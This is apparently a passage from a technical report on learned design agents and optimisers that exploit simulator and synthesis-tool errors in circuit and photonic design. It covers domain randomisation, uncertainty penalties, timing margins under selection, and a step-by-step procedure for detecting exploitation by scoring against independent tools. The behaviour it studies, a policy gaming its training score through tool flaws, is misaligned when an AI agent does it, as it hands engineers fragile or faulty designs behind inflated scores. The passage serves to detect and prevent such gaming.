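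Predicting a single shape for each layout leaves out the variation between copies. Azimi and colleagues addressed this by feeding random numbers into their network along with the layout, so one layout produces a range of possible shapes. As of March 2026, they had not used the network inside an optimiser.

An optimiser could exploit the network's errors on unusual layouts, as it could with the refitted simulators described earlier. The network can also become less accurate as the factory's equipment and materials change. Azimi and colleagues propose updating it continuously with new data from the factory, which would help with the second problem.

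### Varying the simulator

Robotics researchers ran into this problem in the 1990s. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved neural networks in simulation to control a small two-wheeled robot. They gave the simulated sensors and motors either no noise, the amount they had measured on the real robot, or twice that amount. They ran evolution five times at each noise level for two tasks, then loaded the evolved networks onto the robot and rated how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

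| Noise in the simulator | Match when avoiding obstacles (out of 10) | Match when seeking light (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are subjective and each averages only five runs, but some of the failures are easy to explain. Without noise in the simulator, one controller learned to circle the arena forever by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot's turns were never exact, and it hit things because this controller did not use the sensors on one side. With double noise, a light-seeking controller relied on random jumps in its sensor readings to drive both wheels forward. The real readings were less noisy, so the robot jittered from side to side and made little progress.

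The second failure shows that adding noise is not enough, because an optimiser can use noise that is always present. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, therefore recommends changing the simulator between trials, including the amount of noise. Features that the simulator models reasonably well should vary only about as much as the model could be wrong. Features with no basis in reality should vary so much that no controller can rely on them.

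Jakobi tested this with a robot that had to remember which side a light had been on and then turn that way at a junction. The simulator was about 300 lines of code. It treated the maze as a plain corridor and, at the junction, used invented sensor readings that changed in every trial. The controllers that did well in every trial also worked reliably on the real robot.

This approach, now usually called domain randomisation, fails if the designers overlook an unrealistic feature of the simulator and leave it constant. Jakobi warns that too much variation prevents any successful controller from evolving.

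For hardware, engineers could shift a field solver's grid by a random fraction of a cell, vary the wiring capacitance, or change a synthesis tool's settings. For example, the rewrite that replaced 20 XNOR gates with 10 scored 0.25 with one Yosys option off, but would have tied at 1.00 with it on. Choosing the setting at random would give an average score of about 0.63, which still rewards the useless rewrite. Using the worse of the two scores would remove the reward. Varying the settings exposes only errors that depend on them, so neither method would help with the rewritten adder carry, which Yosys overrated under both settings.

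Recent circuit-sizing agents already train under varied conditions. *GLOVA* (2025) uses risk-sensitive reinforcement learning and tests each circuit against random differences between transistors, as well as changes in voltage and temperature. It needs up to 80 times fewer samples than earlier methods that account for variation. However, according to *PPAAS*, training one policy for many specifications takes far more samples when the policy must also cope with such variation.

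### Penalties for uncertainty, and margins

Another option is to lower the score of designs that the tools are unsure about. An engineer can run several models, or one model under several conditions, and minimise

$$\text{average cost} + \kappa \times \text{standard deviation},$$

where a larger κ means more caution. Lazarov and colleagues point out that κ is hard to choose and that the formula can reject a better design. Suppose design A always costs 10, while design B costs 10 half the time and 4 the other half. B is never worse than A. But B has an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 3, so with κ = 2 its penalised cost is 13, and the optimiser picks A.

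The penalty also depends on the models disagreeing. If they all leave out the same wire capacitance, their predictions will be wrong but similar, so the penalty will be small.

A simpler change is to require a margin. Suppose a signal must arrive within 1,000 picoseconds and the timing model's errors are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 20 picoseconds. A design predicted to take 1,000 picoseconds will be late half the time. One predicted to take 960 has a margin of two standard deviations and will be late about 2.3% of the time.

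As with the sign-off margin discussed earlier, both figures are too optimistic if an agent chose the design for its predicted speed. Suppose the candidates' real delays also have a standard deviation of 20 picoseconds, and the agent keeps the design with the lowest predicted delay out of 100. On average, the model underestimates that design's delay by about 35 picoseconds.

| Predicted delay | Chance of being late, design chosen at random | Chance of being late, best of 100 |
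|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ps | 50% | 99% |
| 960 ps | 2.3% | 37% |
| 936 ps | 0.07% | 2.3% |

(The last column assumes a typical winner, predicted to be 71 picoseconds faster than the average candidate.) Getting back to a 2.3% risk therefore takes a margin of 64 picoseconds instead of 40. The larger margin requires a slower clock or larger, faster gates. No reasonable margin would protect against a bug that makes a few designs look hundreds of picoseconds faster than they are.

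### How to detect exploitation

None of these remedies removes every error, so researchers also need a way to notice when training has begun to exploit one. The following procedure uses tools that most teams already have:

1. Save copies of the policy at regular points in training, including the start.
2. Have each copy design circuits or devices for the same tasks, some of which it never trained on. Take its designs as they come, without picking the best.
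3. Score every design with the training tool and with a tool that has played no part in training, such as a commercial synthesis program or a simulation of the extracted layout.
4. For designs scored by a field solver, refine the mesh while keeping the shape fixed.
5. Change each important dimension by a few nanometres, or by whatever the factory's variation is, and record how far the score drops.
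6. Plot the average of each result against training time.

Refining the mesh can also give an estimate of the true score. If the error shrinks with the square of the cell size, as it does for the wave speed on a regular grid, then

$$S_{\text{true}} \approx S_{\text{fine}} + \frac{S_{\text{fine}} - S_{\text{coarse}}}{3},$$

where the fine cells are half the size of the coarse ones. A device that transmits 92% of the light on the coarse mesh and 80% on the fine one would really transmit about 76%. The formula does not hold near sharp metal corners, where a third, finer mesh is needed to see whether the score settles.

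The warning sign is a training score that keeps rising while the independent score stalls or falls. Growing sensitivity to small changes in dimensions also points to fragile designs, though some increase is normal because well-optimised devices tend to be more sensitive than poor ones.

A comparison with plain search helps show what the policy has learned. Researchers can sample designs for each task from the untrained policy and keep the one with the best training score, using enough samples that the average score of the kept designs matches the trained policy's average. If the kept designs do as badly on the second tool as the trained policy's designs, training has done no more than search would have. If the trained policy's designs do worse, and the gap also appears on tasks it never trained on, the policy has probably learned a reusable exploit.

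The test needs enough designs to detect a small change. If the difference between the two tools' scores has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across designs, detecting a two-point change between two copies of the policy takes about 200 designs from each. Zhang and colleagues had a good basis for such a test, since they scored answers to 200 tasks with both toolchains every 20 updates. But only 24 designs had usable scores throughout their main comparison, which would leave an uncertainty of nearly three points either way under the same assumption.

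When the plot reveals a gap, researchers can simplify the designs with the largest gaps until each gap disappears, which shows what feature the training tool overrates. They can then add a gate or correct the tool. If they add the second tool to the reward instead, the next round of checking will need a different tool.
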